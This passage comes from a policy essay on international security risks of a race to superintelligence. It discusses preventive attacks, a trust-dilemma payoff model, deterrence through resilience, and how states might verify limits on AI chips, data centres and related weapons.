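If sabotage failed or came too late, a rival might turn to open attack. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against an American race to superintelligence on these grounds. People who favour the race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If both assumptions are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it. The United States could avoid this risk only if it could hide the project, or if its rivals either did not understand the danger or thought they could win the race themselves.

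Katzke and Futerman expect that a rival might prefer a limited cyber or conventional attack, hoping the war would not escalate. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with weak AI, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

The historical evidence is mixed. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites, but the United States let China test its first bomb. That bomb could not disarm the United States, so waiting was fairly safe. Mueller cites the opposite case of Japan in 1941, which began a disastrous war because its leaders thought their position would only get worse. He also notes that China might not attack at all, and might instead let the United States develop the technology first, then steal or copy it and expect to use it better.

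Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it were sure the other would too. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, racing alone 2, both racing 1, and holding back alone 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the other is less than 50 per cent likely to be racing, so inspections that lowered this estimate could prevent the race.

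If racing alone were worth 4, each state would do better by racing, whatever the other did, and reassurance would not help. Katzke and Futerman rate racing alone lower because the winner might provoke a war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. Leaders who expect an easy victory would rate it higher.

### Making an attack less attractive

According to Mueller, a state can deter a preventive attack on an AI project by protecting the project, threatening to retaliate, or making peace more attractive to the rival.

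The leading state has to pay for protection in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. The threat of retaliation is believable against a large missile attack but not against sabotage that nobody can trace. Threatening to respond in kind may not deter a losing state, since it might gladly give up its own AI sector to destroy the leader's better one. Rewards such as shared technology work best if they continue only while the rival behaves well, but they may also make the rival stronger.

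These approaches can conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because a state is less frightening to its rivals when they can sabotage it. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities, along with a mutual promise not to attack them. Mazarr's approach is probably safer in a slow race, but in a fast one the rival might treat the new bunkers as proof of the plan it feared.

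Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (RAND, April 2026). They propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appear, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep future leaders' options open.

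Much of this would also suit a threatened rival, which could add spare communication channels or keep more submarines at sea without threatening anyone's cities. Countering the adversary's weapons without causing alarm is harder, because an interceptor built to stop a new Chinese missile could also help stop China's retaliation.

### What inspectors could check

States could avoid some of these dangers by agreeing on limits, if each could check that the other was keeping to them.

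| Limit on | How a rival could check | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors in orbit | Track satellites and inspect them before launch | Disguise interceptors as other satellites |
| Large radars and silos | Photograph them from space | Difficult, because they take years to build |
| Large data centres | Watch their heat and power use, and visit them | Spread the work over many ordinary sites |
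| Advanced AI chips | Count them at the few factories that make them, and track their location | Smuggle chips or build a secret factory |
| Automated AI research | Inspect the work inside data centres | Move it to an undeclared site |
| Software that finds launchers or submarines | No reliable method | Keep a copy |

New START allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year, so each country could confirm the other's numbers without learning where every mobile launcher was. AI inspections might have to reveal more. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military AI look much alike, and inspectors close enough to tell them apart could learn commercial and military secrets.

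Katzke and Futerman disagree, at least about superintelligence. They think a project to build it would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy. That might be true of a secret government laboratory, but in 2026 AI companies sell their most capable models to the public and use them for their own research.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest tracking the location of chips and using AI to help inspect data centres. In principle, an AI inspector could examine a project and report only whether it broke the rules, which would protect the owner's secrets. But both states would have to trust the inspector, and neither would want one that the other had built alone.

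Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise through a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on markers, such as separate hardware for military systems. Companies might join to keep their access to valuable markets. The markers could help inspectors identify declared systems, but a state that wanted to hide a disarming technology would not use them.

MIRI would set the limit earlier, on chip production and the concentration of chips in data centres. These are much easier to monitor than what a model can do, but the limit would also delay medical and other civilian uses of AI. It would have to take effect before an AI discovers how to find launchers, because the finished program may need far fewer chips than the AI that invented it.

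Even after a discovery, states could limit the equipment needed to use it. They could cap the number of interceptors. They could also agree on areas of ocean where they would not hunt each other's missile submarines, although a rival would struggle to detect a quiet attack submarine or a small drone in those areas. States could also promise not to break into each other's nuclear command networks, but nobody could verify that promise from outside, so each state would still have to search its own networks for intruders.
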